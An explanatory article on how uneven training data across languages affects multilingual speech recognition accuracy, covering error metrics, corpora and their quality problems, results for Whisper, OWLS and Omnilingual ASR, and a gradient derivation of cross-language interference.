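# Unequal language representation in multilingual speech recognition training and its effect on low-resource accuracy

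## Background: how one model learns to transcribe many languages

Automatic speech recognition converts recorded speech into written text. Dictation software, automatic captions and voice assistants rely on it. Developers can build a separate system for each language, but many now train one model on dozens or hundreds of languages together. A shared model costs less to maintain, and *A Survey of Multilingual Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Yadav and Sitaram, 2022) gives a second reason to build one, which is that a language with few recordings may benefit from sound patterns the model has learned from languages with many. The supply of recordings is very uneven. OpenAI trained Whisper, its widely used recogniser, on 680,000 hours of speech, most of it English, according to *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). It is not obvious whether languages with few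 recordings fare worse because English dominates the training, or still do better in the shared model than they would alone.

### From sound to text

Software first cuts a recording into short overlapping slices. In Whisper, each slice covers 25 milliseconds and a new one starts every 10 milliseconds, so 30 seconds of speech becomes 3,000 slices. Each slice is a list of 128 numbers giving the strength of the sound in different frequency bands. A large neural network, the encoder, then replaces these lists with new ones, computed from each slice and the speech around it. Another component turns the encoder's output into text, and two kinds are common.

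One is a thin layer that uses connectionist temporal classification (CTC). For every slice, it gives a probability to each character in the alphabet. A recording has many more slices than letters, so the same letter comes out many times in a row and software merges the repeats. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of "dinner", which simple merging would turn into "diner". CTC therefore adds a blank symbol, which separates the two n's and also covers silences. The software deletes the blanks after merging the repeats. Many slice-by-slice sequences reduce to the same word, and training adds up their probabilities, so nobody has to mark where each letter falls in the recording.

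The other kind is a decoder, a second network that writes the transcript one token (a character or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes the probabilities for the next token from the encoder's output and the tokens already written. A decoder thus learns which letters and words tend to follow one another in a language, which a CTC layer by itself does not. It learns this from the transcripts, so it has little to learn from when a language has few of them.

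*Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's system for more than 1,600 languages, which has CTC and decoder versions built on the same encoders. All of the languages share the encoder and a single inventory of 9,812 characters. As a result, the model can transcribe speech in another language's script, an error that a single-language system could hardly make and that causes nearly every character to count as wrong. The CTC versions often made this error, particularly on languages with little data. The decoder versions accept an optional code for the language and script, and supplying it largely fixed the problem.

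### Loss, gradient steps and the two stages of training

A network computes its output using parameters, adjustable numbers that start more or less random. The largest Omnilingual encoder has about 6.5 billion. Training compares the model's output with a correct transcript and measures the mismatch as a single number, the loss. With a decoder, the loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01.

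A procedure called backpropagation then calculates how the loss would change if each parameter moved a little. The resulting list of slopes, called the gradient, points in the direction in which the loss would rise fastest, so a training step moves all the parameters a small distance the opposite way. Keren and colleagues trained their CTC models for 200,000 steps, each on a batch of about 4.2 hours of speech. Because the languages share parameters, a step that lowers the loss on Spanish also changes how the model transcribes Lao, for better or worse. The languages that make up most of the batches influence the parameters most.

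Developers train most current systems in two stages because transcribed audio costs much more than plain audio. The first stage, pre-training, usually needs no transcripts. In wav2vec 2.0, the method behind the Omnilingual encoders, the software hides parts of a recording and trains the encoder to pick the missing sound from a set that includes 100 wrong candidates. Meta ran this stage on 4.3 million hours of audio. In the second stage, fine-tuning, developers attach a CTC layer or a decoder and continue training on transcribed speech.

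Inequality between languages can enter at either stage, and a language can be better represented in one than in the other. Uneme, an endangered language of Nigeria, is an extreme case. In *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages*, Chen, Adeleke and Downey (2026) had about eight hours of Uneme recordings from their own fieldwork to train a recogniser with, but the encoders they started from had not been trained on any Uneme.

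### Counting errors

The standard score is the word error rate (WER). Software lines up the system's output with a correct transcript and counts the fewest changes that separate them: words substituted ($S$), words deleted ($D$) and words inserted ($I$). It divides the total by $N$, the number of words in the correct transcript:

$$\text{WER} = 100 \times \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

The character error rate (CER) is calculated the same way, but with characters instead of words. Suppose a speaker says "wait upstairs" and the system writes "wait up the stairs". Turning "upstairs" into three words counts as one substitution and two insertions, so the WER is three errors over two words, or 150%. In characters, the system has only inserted "the" and two spaces, so the CER is five errors over the 13 characters of the correct transcript (counting its space), or 38%.

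WER can exceed 100% because nothing limits the number of insertions. A system that wrote nothing would score exactly 100%, since every word would count as a deletion, so any higher score is worse by this measure than writing nothing. Such scores occur for languages with little training speech. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), the paper that introduced Whisper, reports WERs between 102% and 108% on Assamese for six versions of the model, and 229% on Amharic for one of them. Chen and colleagues measured a WER of 162% on slow, careful Uneme, against 99.7% on natural speech, probably because their training recordings contained only natural speech. A few such languages can greatly raise a system's average WER across many languages, so it helps to know its WER on the worst language as well as the mean.

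### Test sets, and why their scores do not line up

Four collections come up again and again in this field.

- For FLEURS, Conneau, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *FLEURS*, had native speakers of 102 languages read translations of the same Wikipedia sentences, about 12 hours per language.
- Common Voice, which Ardila, Branson and colleagues (2019), in *Common Voice*, introduced, consists of sentences that volunteers read aloud and other volunteers check; Mozilla's *Release live* (2025) put it at 38,932 hours in 289 languages.
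- MLS, or Multilingual LibriSpeech, holds some 50,500 hours of audiobooks in eight languages.
- ML-SUPERB is a benchmark that Shi, Berrebbi and colleagues (2023), in *ML-SUPERB*, put together from existing collections in 143 languages, with only ten minutes or one hour of training speech from each collection in each language.

The choice of test set can matter as much as the choice of language. In *ML-SUPERB 2.0*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested one model on Urdu and got a CER of 21.8% on Common Voice and 56.9% on FLEURS. Error rates for English also vary widely with the setting. Jurafsky and Martin give a WER of about 1.4% for clearly read audiobooks and 25.5% for dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. Keren and colleagues caution against comparing results from different benchmarks, because some contain a few speakers recorded in good conditions and others cover a wide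 range of speakers and conditions.

Differences between writing systems add a difficulty even when the recordings are alike. *Language Complexity and Speech Recognition Accuracy* (2024) gives the example of Tatar, which strings suffixes together so that one word can correspond to seven in English. A single wrong letter makes the whole word count as an error. Japanese, Chinese and Thai do not put spaces between words, so it is unclear what counts as a word error. Spelling variants can also raise error rates. In *Advocating Character Error Rate for Multilingual ASR Evaluation*, K, Gopinath and colleagues (2024) scored equally valid spellings of the same spoken sentence against each other. A Māori sentence came out at 40% WER and 4.2% CER, although the only difference was one space. For English, developers have rules that even out spelling variants before scoring, but hundreds of languages have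 no such rules.

K and colleagues conclude that multilingual work should use CER, and most large benchmarks do. They also asked 20 proficient speakers each of English, Malayalam and Arabic to rate transcripts, and CER matched the speakers' rankings better than WER in all three languages. The margin was modest, with a correlation of 0.75 against 0.70 for English. Characters are not a neutral unit either, since a Chinese character carries far more information than a Latin letter. In their Mandarin example, the same sentence in traditional and simplified script differed by 37.5% even in CER.

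The choice of measure also changes the apparent size of a gap. With one set-up, Chen and colleagues got word error rates of 51.1% on English and 78.8% on Yoruba, and character error rates of 16.7% and 30.5%. Yoruba's error rate is about 1.5 times that of English when measured in words and 1.8 times when measured in characters. The safest comparisons are between models that differ only in their training and are tested on the same language and test set.

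### High-resource and low-resource languages

Languages are called high-resource or low-resource depending on how much training speech they have, but there is no agreed cut-off. Keren and colleagues count a language as high-resource above 50 hours of transcribed speech and low-resource below 10, with a middle group between. For another experiment in the same paper, however, they describe languages with 100 to 300 hours as mid-resource and place Welsh and Marathi, which have under 100, in a lower group. Chen and colleagues call Yoruba low-resource, although they train on more than 10 hours of it. A finding about "low-resource languages" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which cut-off was used.

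The label "low-resource" describes how much recorded speech is available for a language, not how many people speak it, and it can go out of date quickly. Pashto has more than 60 million speakers. *From Scarcity to Scale* (Jahani, Dawodi and Baktash, 2026) found that Common Voice had 1.49 hours of Pashto in mid-2023 and 2,768.7 hours by the end of 2025, though volunteers had validated only about a third of the 2025 total.

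### Three meanings of "unequal data degrade accuracy"

High error rates for low-resource languages are not enough to show that unequal representation caused them. ML-SUPERB 2.0 takes about one hour of training speech from each collection in each language, so its fine-tuning data are close to even. Its best configuration still had a mean CER of 15.5% and a CER of 62.7% on its worst language. Unequal pre-training, harder recordings or harder scripts may each explain part of that spread.

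How much unequal data degrade accuracy depends on what the present result is compared with, and there are at least three possible comparisons. Suppose, using invented figures, that a language with five hours of speech has a CER of 30% in a large joint model, meaning one model trained on many languages together. Retraining on the same recordings in a more even mix might lower the CER to 27%. Training a model on the five hours alone might give 45%, and adding a hundred hours of new recordings to the joint model might give 12%. In this example, the uneven mix raises the language's CER by three points, sharing a model with languages that have more recordings lowers it by 15, and the shortage of recordings raises it by 18. Measuring each effect requires a separate experiment.

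To test how the language mix affects accuracy, researchers train the joint model at least twice on the same recordings and change only how often each language is sampled. If the number of training steps stays the same, a more even mix repeats the small languages' few recordings many more times and leaves fewer steps for the large languages. The measured change in accuracy combines both effects, and it can differ between small and large languages.

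Comparing a multilingual model with a single-language model shows whether transfer (improvement in one language caused by training on another) outweighs interference, the corresponding harm. Older results collected by Yadav and Sitaram are mixed. Huang and colleagues in 2013 found that joint training improved all four of their European languages. Tong and colleagues in 2017 found that a joint model of English, French and German did worse than separate models at first, but better after they fine-tuned it on each language in turn. Every language in these two experiments had more than 60 hours of speech, so the results are weak evidence about a language with five hours. Single-language models can now also build on multilingual training. Chen and colleagues trained their Yoruba recogniser on Yoruba only, but their best version used an encoder that other researchers had pre-trained on 147 languages.

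Adding recordings tests the effect of scarcity itself. It is the most expensive of the three experiments, and it is easy to confound. New recordings bring new speakers and subjects, which may resemble the test set more closely than the old ones did. If developers draw training examples in proportion to the hours available, extra hours also raise the language's share of the mix, so the experiment changes both the amount of data and the share unless they hold the share fixed.

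## Training hours and error rates in released systems

The quickest way to look for an effect of unequal data is to compare each language's error rate in a finished system with its hours of training speech. Languages with fewer hours usually have higher error rates, but the strength of this relationship varies considerably between systems, and the hour counts are less certain than they look.

### How the hours divide

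Meta trained XLS-R, an encoder it released in 2021, on 436,000 hours of untranscribed speech in 128 languages. *XLS-R* (Babu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) lists the hours for each language. English has 69,493, or 15.9% of the total. The 24 largest languages together have 98%, as Storey, Harte and Bell (2025) point out in *Language Bias in Self-Supervised Learning for Automatic Speech Recognition*, and the other 104 share 2%. All of the 24 except Kinyarwanda are European, largely because 372,000 of the hours are recordings of the European Parliament. A language's hours have little to do with how many people speak it. Maltese has 9,120 hours and Hindi has 65, while Bulgarian has 17,616 and Japanese has 49.

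*MLS* (Pratap, Xu and colleagues, 2020) is weighted much more heavily towards a single language, with English making up 44,660 of its about 50,700 hours of training speech. German comes second with 1,967 hours and Polish last with 104. Nearly 5,500 people read the English recordings, and 11 read the Polish ones.

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* reports that the first Whisper models were trained on 680,000 hours of audio. Of these, 117,000 hours are speech in 96 languages other than English with transcripts in the same language, and 125,000 hours are non-English speech with English translations. The remaining hours, about 438,000, are English speech with English transcripts. English makes up about 64% of the audio, but about 83% of the hours have English text, so the decoder was trained less on writing other languages than the audio figures suggest.

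Omnilingual ASR includes many more languages with little training data. Its transcribed speech covers 1,690 languages. Of these, 249 have more than 50 hours, 881 have between 10 and 50, and about 550 have fewer than 10. Keren and colleagues give the total as 120,710 hours, but the sources they list add up to about 177,700, so the actual amount is unclear.

A language's share of training can differ from its share of the hours in the corpus. For pre-training, XLS-R and Omnilingual ASR both used a sampling exponent of 0.5, which draws languages in proportion to the square root of their hours. Within one source of recordings, a language with 100 times as much speech as another was sampled about ten times as often.

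### Why some languages have so much more

The cheapest training data is speech that somebody has already recorded and transcribed for another purpose. Parliaments publish debates, volunteers read books aloud and broadcasters caption their programmes, but in a small number of languages. MLS draws on LibriVox, a library of volunteer audiobooks. When Pratap and colleagues built the corpus, LibriVox had 71,507 hours in English, 137 in Polish and 98 in Japanese.

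The recordings also need matching text. The text for about 60,000 hours of the English audiobooks was on four websites, so the team could write a program for each site and download everything. Books in the other languages were scattered over many sites, and some links no longer worked. One site that supplied the text for a third of the German audio redirected every link to an invalid page, so the team had to search for other copies by hand. This work seems to have helped, since 76% of the available Polish hours ended up in the training set, compared with 62% of the English. Most of the imbalance in MLS was already present in LibriVox.

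Written text is just as uneven. Pratap and colleagues also used books from Project Gutenberg to build language models, which help a recogniser choose between likely words. They found 47,677 books in English and 31 in Polish. After filtering, the Polish books lacked 13.4% of the words in the development recordings, compared with 0.18% for the English books.

Most languages have no such archive, so developers have to commission recordings. Keren and colleagues set out to collect ten hours from ten speakers in each of 350 to 400 languages, but could not always find ten speakers in time. Some speakers had no device that supported their script, or were less comfortable writing the language than speaking it, so typists prepared some transcripts and others began as handwritten notes. They collected 3,350 hours in 348 languages, less than a tenth of the hours of English in MLS.

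Keren and colleagues also think that researchers have little incentive to do this work. Better recognition of a small language barely changes scores on popular benchmarks, so such work can look less publishable. Some researchers avoid it for ethical reasons, since outsiders who collect a community's speech may give nothing useful back.

### What an hour of recordings contains

Counting hours means assuming that the audio contains speech, that the speech is in the labelled language and that the transcript matches it. In *Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets*, Lau, Chen and colleagues at Google (2025) checked this for Common Voice, FLEURS and VoxPopuli, the corpus of European Parliament recordings. They asked native speakers of around 40 languages to review 100 random sentences from each language's portion of the data, and also ran automatic checks.

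Taiwanese Southern Min in Common Voice is an extreme case. It has 21 hours of audio, but only 48% of that, about ten hours, is speech, because most prompts are single words or short phrases with silence on either side. A worse problem is that each transcript gives the prompt in two scripts, although the volunteer read it aloud only once. Contributors wrote both because the language has no agreed spelling, and some speakers read only Chinese characters while others read only Latin letters. A model trained on these pairs would learn to write every word twice.

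Some speech data is labelled as the wrong language or variety. Lau and colleagues classified the 3,120 sentences in the Cantonese part of FLEURS and found none in written Cantonese. Around 90% were in Standard Written Chinese, a formal register based largely on Mandarin. The part labelled as Egyptian Arabic was 98.6% Modern Standard Arabic. Whisper's much larger training set appeared to include 9,000 hours of Welsh speech with English translations, more than it had for French or Spanish. Most of this was English speech with English captions, which automatic language detection had misclassified as Welsh. When Keren and colleagues had a second supplier check small samples of their commissioned recordings in 206 languages, they found wrong language codes for 20 of the languages.

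Lau and colleagues found that data quality tends to be higher for languages with more official standards and institutions behind them. VoxPopuli, which covers only well-established European languages, had no labelling problems of this kind and at least 89% speech in every language they measured. In Common Voice, Zulu, Northern Sotho and Haitian Creole each had only one speaker. There are exceptions, such as Danish, whose FLEURS recordings are less than half speech. But a language with few listed hours will often have even fewer usable ones, and some of the errors that seem to come from a shortage of recordings may come from bad ones. Lau and colleagues suggest counting transcribed words instead of hours, which would at least exclude silence from the measure.

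Bad labels also affect the tests. Norwegian has two written standards, Bokmål and Nynorsk. A recogniser trained on Bokmål had a WER of 23.8% on FLEURS, which is mostly Bokmål, and 49.1% on Common Voice, which is mostly Nynorsk. Nearly all of the difference came from substituted words, most of which were the same word in the other standard's spelling. *The ML-SUPERB 2.0 Challenge* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2025) left Norwegian out of its 149-language test for this reason. It also reports that Serbian transcripts were in Latin letters in FLEURS and in Cyrillic in Common Voice, so a model that learned from one would fail on the other even if it recognised every word.

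### Errors against hours in Whisper and OWLS

In 2022 OpenAI's researchers plotted Whisper's WER on each FLEURS language against the hours of transcribed speech it had in that language. They put both on logarithmic scales and fitted a straight line. The WER halved for every 16-fold increase in hours. Since 2 is the fourth root of 16, the line corresponds to

$$\text{WER} \approx c\,H^{-1/4}$$

where $H$ is the number of hours and $c$ is a constant. Ten times as many hours would go with a WER 44% lower, and it would take 256 times as many to get from 40% to 10%. The fit was close. Its $R^2$, the fraction of the variation between languages that the line accounts for, was 0.83.

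Many of the languages that did much worse than the line predicts, including Hebrew, Telugu, Chinese and Korean, have their own scripts and are only distantly related to the Indo-European languages that dominate the training data. The large-v2 version had a WER of 27.1% on Hebrew and 99.0% on Telugu. OpenAI's researchers suggested that these languages may gain little from what the model learns about distant ones, that the system for splitting text into tokens may suit them badly, or that their training data may be worse. Large-v2 had a lower WER on Spanish (3.0%) than on English (4.2%), although Spanish had at most about a quarter as many transcribed hours.

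There is now some evidence for the second reason. Whisper's tokens come from text that was mostly English, so a word in another script may break into many small fragments. *BuzzASR* (Singh, Yadavalli and colleagues, 2026) made a new set of tokens for each of 102 languages and fine-tuned a separate copy of Whisper for each language. The median token length rose from 2.4 to 5.0 characters. Error tended to fall most in languages whose tokens grew most, but the relationship was only moderate and may be partly due to the fine-tuning. If tokens do matter, unequal data can harm a language before the model has processed any of its speech.

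Training hours and error rates were less closely related in OWLS, a set of open models from Carnegie Mellon University and NVIDIA. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) trained the models on up to 360,000 hours of public recordings in 150 languages and tested them on all 102 languages in FLEURS. Training hours accounted for only about half of the variation in error rates ($R^2$ ≈ 0.5). They concluded that no single curve relating hours to errors could easily fit every language.

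It is unclear how much of the gap between 0.83 and 0.5 is due to the languages themselves. Whisper's figure is for word error rates on a logarithmic scale, whereas the OWLS figure combines word error rates for some languages with character error rates for others. Whisper's training hours also spanned a wider range, which makes it easier for a line to explain the variation. Whisper had more hours of English alone than OWLS had in total.

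Chen, Tian and colleagues identify spelling as one cause of the differences between languages. The models often had lower error rates on Spanish and Italian, where letters correspond closely to sounds, than on English and French, despite less training speech. Another cause is how closely the training recordings resemble the test recordings. OWLS draws mainly on 25 public corpora of different kinds, so a thousand hours of one language may be much more like the read sentences in FLEURS than a thousand hours of another. Whisper's recordings all came from captioned audio on the internet, which may have made its hours more alike across languages, although nobody has checked. Error rates for some languages rose as the OWLS training data grew, and Chen, Tian and colleagues suspect interference from similar languages, such as Chinese in the case of Cantonese.

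Bad labels can also weaken the relationship. OpenAI ran the same analysis for translation into English and got an $R^2$ of 0.24, which it attributed partly to mislabelled speech such as the false Welsh. The 0.83 is best read as a result for one system and one kind of data.

A logarithmic scale also has no place for languages with no training speech at all. Chen, Meng and colleagues compared these separately for two systems, Whisper large-v3 and OWSM, an open model of similar design. Whisper's mean CER was 40.7% on languages in its training data and 76.2% on the rest, and OWSM's was 26.0% and 69.3%. On its 15 worst languages, each system averaged about 123%. Teams that entered the challenge brought the mean CER across all languages down by 19.3 points from the best baseline, but the mean for the 15 worst by only 4.1. (The best result on each measure did not always come from the same team.)

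### Omnilingual ASR

Meta released Omnilingual ASR in November 2025. More than 500 of the languages it covers had never had a speech recogniser before. The encoder comes in four sizes, from 300 million parameters to about 7 billion, and the most accurate version, 7B-LLM, adds a decoder of 1.2 billion. Keren and colleagues report that 7B-LLM's mean character error rate (CER) was 3.1% for the 249 languages with more than 50 hours of transcribed speech and 18.0% for the 546 with fewer than 10.

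The share of languages with a CER below 10% is 95% in the top group, 95% in the middle group (10 to 50 hours), and 36% in the bottom group. Taken at face value, this means that a language needs about ten hours of training data and gains little from having more, whereas Whisper's error rate falls steadily as training hours increase.

The more likely explanation is that the groups were tested on different kinds of recordings. Many languages in the middle group must come from MMS-Lab, which has clear recordings, mostly of religious texts, by only a few speakers in each of 1,143 languages. Other languages have only spontaneous speech, which is much harder to transcribe. In a related experiment, one of Meta's models had a CER of 2.9% on MMS-Lab and 20.3% on the commissioned recordings, though it had been trained on the languages in both. That difference is larger than the one between the top and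 bottom groups. The results by language family also support this explanation. The 83 languages that Keren and colleagues place in an Amazon-basin group average 2.0%, while the 209 Indo-European languages average 9.1%, and it is not plausible that the Amazonian languages did better because they had more training speech.

A further version can attempt a language that had no transcribed speech in its training data if the user supplies a few recordings with transcripts as examples. Keren and colleagues tested this by excluding 32 languages from training. With ten examples, the mean CER was 14.4%, compared with 26.3% for a CTC model without examples. Half of the 32 were high-resource languages, so a new language with little recorded speech might do worse.

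The comparison with Whisper large-v3, which OpenAI trained on about 5 million hours, uses the same languages and recordings for both systems. These are the mean character error rates on four test sets, for the languages that Whisper supports:

| Test set | Languages | Whisper large-v3 | Omnilingual 300M CTC | Omnilingual 7B-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMS-Lab | 66 | 30.9% | 4.7% | 1.0% |
| FLEURS | 81 | 22.6% | 11.8% | 5.6% |
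| Common Voice 22 | 76 | 55.6% | 17.6% | 6.4% |
| MLS | 8 | 2.0% | 4.1% | 2.4% |

Whisper is ahead only on MLS, whose eight languages are all European and include English. On the other benchmarks, a few very high error rates inflate its averages. Its mean error rate is 55.6% on the test portion of Common Voice but 27.3% on the development portion, which covers the same 76 languages. Counting the languages on which each model did better is less sensitive to such outliers. 7B-LLM did better than Whisper on 65 of the 81 FLEURS languages, and on 24 of the 34 that are among the world's 50 most spoken.

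Model size does not fully explain the difference, since the smallest Omnilingual model has about a fifth of Whisper's parameters and still has the lower mean error rate on three of the four test sets. But the two systems differ in too many ways for the table to isolate the effect of a more even language mix. Meta trained on the training portions of FLEURS, MLS and Common Voice, so the test recordings resembled the training data, whereas OpenAI designed Whisper to work without training on the datasets used to test it. Meta also pre-trained Omnilingual ASR on untranscribed speech, and Keren and colleagues gave the 7B-LLM model the expected language and script.

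### Systems released in 2026

Newer systems have lowered the averages again. On FLEURS, the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) gives a mean WER of 6.6% for Alibaba's largest model, against 7.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-Transcribe. These means are based on character errors instead of word errors for some languages, so they are not comparable with Omnilingual's 5.6%. The report also highlights the model's 2.2% error rate on Cantonese, but the Cantonese sentences in FLEURS are in formal written Chinese, so that figure may not carry over to everyday Cantonese.

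BuzzASR (Singh and colleagues, September 2026) offers a broader comparison of open models, testing them on 102 languages with FLEURS and, where available, Common Voice. Omnilingual's 7B model was still the strongest of the existing systems. Fine-tuned copies of Whisper had a lower CER than Omnilingual's model on 42 languages, but that figure uses the better of two fine-tuning methods for each language, and neither method alone had a lower CER on more than 36. Two recent models of about 2 billion parameters, Qwen3-ASR and Cohere Transcribe, did worse than the fine-tuned copies on 94 and 99 languages respectively, partly because some of the systems compared do not support all 102 languages.

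Fine-tuning helped most with the languages that Whisper had recognised worst. Singh and colleagues used at most 100 hours of speech per language, and for 25 languages only the ten or so hours in FLEURS. The median character error rate across all 102 languages fell from 15.5% to 7.6%. In the half that Whisper had recognised worst, the error rate typically fell to less than a third of its former level, and for Amharic and Maltese it fell to less than a sixth. English, French and Russian, which Whisper already recognised well, improved little or not at all, while Finnish and Marathi became much worse, apparently because the fine-tuning was unstable. Some of the gain must come from training and testing on similar recordings. Models trained only on FLEURS did slightly worse when tested on other speech.

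Whether a language counts as high-resource depends on the system. Maltese is among the 24 languages with the most training data in XLS-R, but Whisper large-v2 had a word error rate of 76.6% on it.

Another recent model had its lowest error rate on languages with a middling amount of training data. *MoLGE* (2026) describes a recogniser that sends each recording to a part of the network specialised in one group of languages. Its developers trained it on 13,758 hours in 495 languages, all from public corpora. The mean CER was 23.4% for languages with under 10 hours, 15.6% for those with 10 to 50 and 18.0% for those with more than 50. The network picked the right group for 93% of recordings in the middle band but only 81% in the top band, which may explain the top band's higher error rate. The tests may also have differed in difficulty between bands, as in Omnilingual ASR.

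### Few recordings or a small share

All of these comparisons set different languages side by side within one model, so they cannot separate the effect of too few recordings from that of too small a share of the training. If developers draw examples in proportion to hours, a language's share is $p = H/T$, where $T$ is the total for all languages. Putting this into Whisper's fitted line gives

$$\text{WER} \approx c\,(pT)^{-1/4} = c'\,p^{-1/4}$$

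Because $T$ is the same for every language in the model, it only changes the constant, and the line fits shares exactly as well as hours, with the same $R^2$ of 0.83. This is roughly true of Whisper, which OpenAI trained for two to three passes over the whole dataset. Sampling languages more evenly, as Meta did, does not remove the problem, since languages with more hours generally still have larger shares.

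Telugu, for example, may need new recordings, or developers may only need to sample the existing ones more often. Fine-tuning on one language, as in BuzzASR, does not show which it needs either, because it trains the model on that language alone for a while and usually adds new recordings at the same time.

Separating the effect of a language's training hours from the effect of its share of the training data requires models that differ in only one of the two. Chen, Tian and colleagues scaled down the whole OWLS training set, which reduced the hours but left each language's share roughly unchanged. Keren and colleagues used the same recordings but changed how often they sampled each language.

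## How language shares enter the gradient

A language with a larger share of the training examples has more influence on the shared parameters. Whether this helps or harms another language depends on how closely the two languages' gradients align. A short derivation shows both effects and applies to text models as well as speech models.

### The share-weighted gradient

Let $p_l$ be the share of language $l$, meaning the fraction of training examples that come from it, and let $L_l(\theta)$ be its average loss when the parameters have the values $\theta$. If software draws examples in proportion to the shares, the expected loss is a weighted sum, as Choi, Xin and colleagues (2023), in *Order Matters in the Presence of Dataset Imbalance for Multilingual Learning*, set out for text models:

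$$L(\theta) = \sum_l p_l\, L_l(\theta)$$

The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. If $g_l$ is the gradient of $L_l$, the expected gradient of the joint loss is $\sum_l p_l\, g_l$, and a training step of size $\eta$ moves the parameters by $-\eta \sum_l p_l\, g_l$. For a small step, the loss of language $j$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_j \approx -\eta \sum_l p_l \langle g_j, g_l \rangle = -\eta \Big( p_j \lVert g_j \rVert^2 + \sum_{l \neq j} p_l \langle g_j, g_l \rangle \Big)$$

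The angle brackets denote the inner product of two gradients, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. The term with $p_j$ is the effect of the language's own recordings. It can only lower the language's loss, but it is small when the language's share is small. The remaining sum is the effect of the other languages, each weighted by its share, and can raise or lower the loss. If the inner product of two languages' gradients is positive, a step for one also lowers the other's loss. If it is negative, the step raises the other's loss, which is how *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) defines a gradient conflict.

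### Ten hours among eleven thousand

If a model trains on three languages with 10,000, 1,000 and 10 hours of speech, and all utterances are equally long, their shares under natural sampling are 90.8%, 9.1% and 0.09%. The model then receives 1,000 gradients from the largest language for every one from the smallest. *Large-Scale Multilingual Speech Recognition with a Streaming End-to-End Model* (Kannan, Datta and colleagues, 2019) describes the imbalance in these terms for a Google recogniser of nine Indian languages.

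A batch of 256 utterances contains on average 0.23 from the smallest language. The probability that it contains at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.000908)^{256} \approx 0.21$$

so about four steps in five include nothing from this language.

These gaps are not a large problem in themselves. When an utterance from the language appears, it makes up 1/256 of the batch, or 0.39%, which is more than four times the language's share, so the average over many steps matches that share. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) tested whether random gaps explain why models learn rare categories slowly. They trained small models on the complete dataset at every step, which removes the gaps, and the models still learned the rare categories slowly, so the low weight is enough to cause the delay.

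A sampling exponent of 0.5 would raise the smallest language's share to 2.3%, but the model would go through that language's ten hours of audio about 32 times for each pass over the largest language.

### When a common language helps or harms a rare one

Researchers usually express the agreement between two gradients as a cosine, which is the inner product divided by the lengths of both gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. Take a rare language with a share of 0.01 and a common one with 0.99, and suppose their gradients have the same length $G$ and a cosine of $c$. The rare language's loss then changes by

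$$\Delta L_{\text{rare}} \approx -\eta G^2 (0.01 + 0.99\,c)$$

The table gives this change in units of $\eta G^2$, together with the change if both languages had a share of one half.

| Cosine | Rare language has 1% of examples | Both languages have 50% |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | +0.089 (loss rises) | −0.45 |
| 0 | −0.010 | −0.50 |
| +0.1 | −0.109 | −0.55 |

When the cosine between the two languages' gradients is −0.1, the common language's data raises the rare language's loss about ten times as much as the rare language's own recordings lower it, so the rare language gets worse. At +0.1, the common language's data lowers the rare language's loss about ten times as much as those recordings do. The common language's loss falls by nearly the same amount in both cases, 0.989 units at −0.1 and 0.991 at +0.1.

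A language with a small share depends heavily on the other languages' gradients, which can greatly help or harm it. A language with share $p$ stops improving when the cosine between its gradient and the average gradient of the others falls to $-p/(1-p)$, assuming for simplicity that the two gradients are equally long. At a share of one half, this threshold is −1, so only completely opposed gradients would stop the language from improving. At a share of 1%, it is about −0.01. If the rare language's gradient were five times as long as the others' average, perhaps because the model had not yet learned much of that language, the threshold would be about −0.05.

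There is some evidence that these cosines identify languages that help each other. In *GradSim*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2023) trained text classifiers to recognise sentiment in 12 African languages. One model for all 12 had an average F1 score of 60.0 (F1 measures accuracy, with a maximum of 100), and separate models for each language averaged 68.3. When they grouped languages with similar gradients and trained one model for each of the four groups, the average was 71.3. They found that the best grouping depended on the subject matter of the training text as well as on the languages.

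A single cosine for the whole model can also hide conflicting gradients in individual layers, because the inner product sums the contributions of every layer. In speech models, *Objective Soups* (2025) found strongly negative cosines in only 20–30% of the layers.

The first-order formula becomes less useful when a language is near its own lowest loss, because its gradient is then close to zero. Li and Gong (2021), in *Robust Optimization for Multilingual Translation with Imbalanced Data*, add the next term. Their work concerns text translation, but the argument does not depend on the kind of data. If the other languages move the parameters by $d$, the loss changes by about

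$$\Delta L_j \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^{\top} H_j\, d$$

where $H_j$, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how sharply the loss curves around that point. Near a minimum this quantity cannot be negative. Any movement tends to raise the loss, and it does so more if the curve is sharp or the movement long. Li and Gong suspect that small languages suffer most from this, since a model can fit a few examples early on and the large languages then keep moving the parameters for the rest of training.

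One test of part of this account used translated TED talks, with Russian as the large language and Belarusian as the small one. Russian dominated training after the early stage, and by then the two languages' gradients were almost at right angles. For a language with a 1% share, the angle at which training switches from helping to harming it is also close to a right angle, so a cosine near zero is consistent with either.

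### Speed of learning and end point

If one setting of the parameters gives every language its lowest possible loss, it also gives the lowest weighted sum, whatever the (positive) shares are. Unequal shares then affect only how quickly the model gets there. Kunstner and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately simple problem in which each category has its own parameters and a bowl-shaped loss. After $t$ steps of size $\alpha$, the fraction of the initial distance that remains for a category with weight $\pi$ is

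$$(1 - \alpha \pi)^t$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the largest of the three languages above covers 91% of the distance in one step. The middle one needs about seven steps to cover half the distance, and the smallest needs about 760. Much larger steps would make training unstable for the largest language.

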